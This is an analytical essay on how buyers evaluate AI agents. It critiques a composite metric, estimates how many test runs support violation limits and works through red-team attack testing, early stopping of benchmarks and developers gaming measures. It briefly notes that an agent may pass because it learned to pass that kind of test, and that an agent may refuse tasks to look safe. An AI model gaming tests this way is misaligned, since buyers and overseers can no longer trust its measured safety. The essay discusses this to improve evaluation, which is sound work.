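*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) proposes CLEAR, a composite of cost, latency, efficacy (task success), assurance (security and policy compliance) and reliability. Its best-known claim is that the composite predicts "production success" with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for accuracy alone.

However, the correlations show only how well each score agrees with expert opinion. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments each looked at results on 40 tasks and rated the agents' readiness for deployment on a five-point scale. Some agreement with CLEAR was almost guaranteed, because the experts said they valued reliability most, followed by compliance and cost, and CLEAR includes all three. The study did not put any agent into production, so it did not test whether the experts' ratings or the composite score would have predicted actual failures.

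Mehta also does not state what the correlations compare. A correlation of 0.41 with the reported p-value of 0.03 implies about 28 observations under the usual test, which matches none of the study's counts of six agents, 15 experts and 40 tasks per expert.

The study's results for the six agents contain other errors. These are the four that matter for the comparison:

| Agent | Task success | Cost per task | Latency (seconds) | Policy adherence | All of eight attempts succeed |
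|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 74.1% | $5.12 | 12.7 | 0.91 | 61.2% |
| Plan-Execute | 71.9% | $1.24 | 6.8 | 0.88 | 64.5% |
| Domain-Tuned | 70.3% | $0.27 | 3.8 | 0.93 | 72.8% |
| ReAct-GPT-o3 | 68.7% | $0.31 | 4.2 | 0.85 | 52.1% |

Mehta places ReAct-GPT-o3 on the Pareto frontier, but Domain-Tuned, a smaller model trained for this kind of work, beats it on every measure. He also says Plan-Execute dominates Reflexion, which is impossible because Reflexion has higher task success.

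The accuracy figures contain a more serious inconsistency. Overall, ReAct-GPT4, another of the six agents, is listed at 72.3% and Domain-Tuned at 70.3%. But when the published results for the six fields of work are averaged, weighted by the number of tasks in each, Domain-Tuned leads by 73.4% to 70.5%. If the results by field are right, Domain-Tuned would also have beaten ReAct-GPT4 on accuracy alone.

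CLEAR's default weights also show the danger of averaging. Mehta calls policy violations "hard failures", but policy adherence gets a weight of 0.2, the same as cost. The gap between the best and worst agents in policy adherence changes the composite score by only 0.022 points. The gap in cost changes it by 0.2, because the formula stretches cost to the full scale. Users can change the weights, but treating violations as hard failures requires a limit that rules out agents with too many of them.

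A buyer could have chosen an agent from these measurements without the composite. On the overall figures, Domain-Tuned has the lowest expected cost of the six agents if a failure costs less than about $61.

### How many runs a limit needs

The example so far treats every rate as known, but a firm has to estimate it from a limited number of runs. If an agent commits no violations in n independent runs, the 95% upper bound on its true violation rate is

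1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

Zero violations in 300 runs therefore gives an upper bound of about 1%. The firm needs 149 clean runs to support its 2% limit for refunds. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a tester needs almost 3,000 clean runs to support a limit of 0.1%.

The number of test runs needed rises quickly once failures occur. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests control programs for simulated robots, gives the number needed to show with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5%. It is 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

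Agent B breaks a rule in 1% of runs, so testing would probably find some violations. Three violations in 300 runs give an upper bound of about 2.6%, which is over the 2% limit. Six in 600 runs give an upper bound just under it. Agent C's attack success rate is exactly at the 5% limit, so no number of runs could be expected to show that it is below the limit.

If the firm looks only at the measured rate, bad agents can pass by luck. A's true violation rate is 4%, but it would commit two or fewer violations in a 100-run test about 23% of the time. READY's margin and confidence bound guard against this.

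These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble the agent's future work. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks provide less evidence than 300 runs on different tasks, because an agent often behaves the same way each time it repeats a task. If every repeat of a task ended the same way, 300 runs without a failure would support an upper bound on the failure rate no lower than about 10%. Kaur adds that an agent may pass because it has learned to pass that kind of test.

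A more revealing test can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a tester can provoke harm from an unsafe agent 90% of the time and from a safe one 10% of the time. Kaur calculates that one failed attempt to provoke harm is then as good evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless runs of a fixed test that has to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. The percentages are illustrative, but they show why a buyer can learn more from a few hours of skilled attack than from thousands of ordinary requests. A high attack success rate does not by itself make a test useful, because an attack that works on every agent does not help the buyer choose between them.

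A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety when an agent can try repeatedly and keep partial progress. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses a dangerous task with four steps, where an agent failed all ten tests of each step. From this record, we can be 97.5% confident that the agent's chance of completing the task is at most 1% over at least 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but over only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed. Both numbers assume that the agent is no more likely to complete a step in deployment than in the tests, which the tests cannot establish.

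### When partial results are enough

Differences in success rate also take many runs to establish. If A and B each attempt a separate set of tasks, a difference between 84% and 79% becomes statistically significant at about 460 runs per agent, and a buyer who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about 940. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026), which compares ways for agents to recover from errors, likewise finds that differences of 5 to 10 percentage points take hundreds or thousands of runs per option to establish.

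The firm may not need that much certainty. For the isolated research, A is worth its extra 30 cents if its true success rate is at least 0.3 percentage points higher than B's. After 100 runs each with the results above, there is already about an 80% chance that A is that much better, assuming no prior reason to favour either agent. If the two are equally good, choosing A loses the firm only 30 cents per task.

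Giving both agents the same tasks also helps, because the comparison then no longer depends on which agent got the easier ones. Huang and Shen (2026), in *ParEvalLayer*, use such paired results to decide whether a benchmark run can stop early. The buyer first fixes the improvement a new agent must show, the groups of tasks the test must cover and the maximum number of tasks. The program then resamples the observed differences many times to see how often chance would reverse the conclusion. It reports one of four results:

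- promote: the new agent is better by the required amount;
- reject: it is not better by that amount;
- continue: the test needs more tasks;
- abstain: the test has reached its limit without a clear answer.

Huang and Shen replayed published results as if each test had stopped early. They counted a share of tasks as sufficient if wrong decisions stayed below 5% and no more than a quarter of comparisons remained unresolved. By this standard, 15% of the tasks were enough to tell which agent scored higher on AppWorld (using apps), 20% on OSWorld-Verified (using a computer), 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of that benchmark, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved after 95% of the tasks.

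The high share for SWE-bench Verified probably reflects its many near-ties, for which "abstain" can be a useful answer.

Running the cheapest tasks first is a poor way to save money. On τ-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks accounted for only 11.5% of the cost, but a rule that used only those tasks missed four of the five cases in which one agent was better by more than five points. These cases come from only four agents. The replays test whether a partial run agrees with the full benchmark, not whether either predicts results on a buyer's own tasks. A buyer who checks a live test repeatedly and stops at the first favourable result also needs a stricter rule than the one used in the replays.

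### The cost of measuring and the risk of gaming

Running A, B and C 600 times each would cost $1,350 at the prices above. Checking the 1,800 records for violations could cost much more, since it would take 150 hours at five minutes per record. For a firm with 1,000 refunds a month, choosing B over C saves about $2,050 a month, so the savings could cover the cost of testing fairly soon. A firm with 20 refunds a month would save only $41 a month and should probably keep a person in charge of refunds.

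A buyer can save money by measuring only what could change the decision. Attack success rates do not matter for the isolated research. For refunds, it makes sense to check first whether an agent stays within the limits, because the buyer can reject one that clearly exceeds them without measuring its success rate precisely.

Developers also start optimizing for any new measure once buyers use it. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that developers who submit to a leaderboard repeatedly can tune a model even to a hidden test set. Repeated attempts can get an agent past a limit too. If A's developer could take the 100-run violation test five times and publish the best result, A would have about a 73% chance of passing the 2% limit at least once.

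Developers have less reason to make an agent look safe by having it refuse tasks, because the expected-cost calculation counts each refusal as a failure. A test is harder to game if the buyer runs it on private cases, fixes the limits in advance and allows one attempt per version of the agent.

### When a leaderboard is enough for a shortlist

A buyer who cannot measure every agent can use a leaderboard to decide which ones to measure. An agent too far below the leader cannot be cheaper overall, even if it is free to run, because its extra failures cost more than running the leader. If the leader costs c₁ per task and a failure costs L, another agent can have a lower expected cost only if its success rate trails the leader's by less than c₁/L.

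For the reviewed drafts, this distance is $1.20/$5, or 24 percentage points, so the firm should consider every agent that scores above 60%. For the isolated research, it is 1.2 points. The firm can then use the leaderboard and A's price to rule out B and C without knowing what they cost.

If the firm sets limits, it has to work down the list until it finds an agent that meets them. For refunds, A does not meet them and B does. B costs $0.90 per task and each failure costs $40, so C could be cheaper overall only if its success rate were within 2.25 points of B's, and it is further below than that.

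This shortcut works only if failures cost about the same with each agent and leaderboard success rates carry over to the buyer's own tasks (predictive validity). Because the scores are uncertain, the shortlist should extend a few points past the formula's cutoff. A leaderboard that omits the scaffold or mixes results from different test conditions is a poor basis for even a shortlist.
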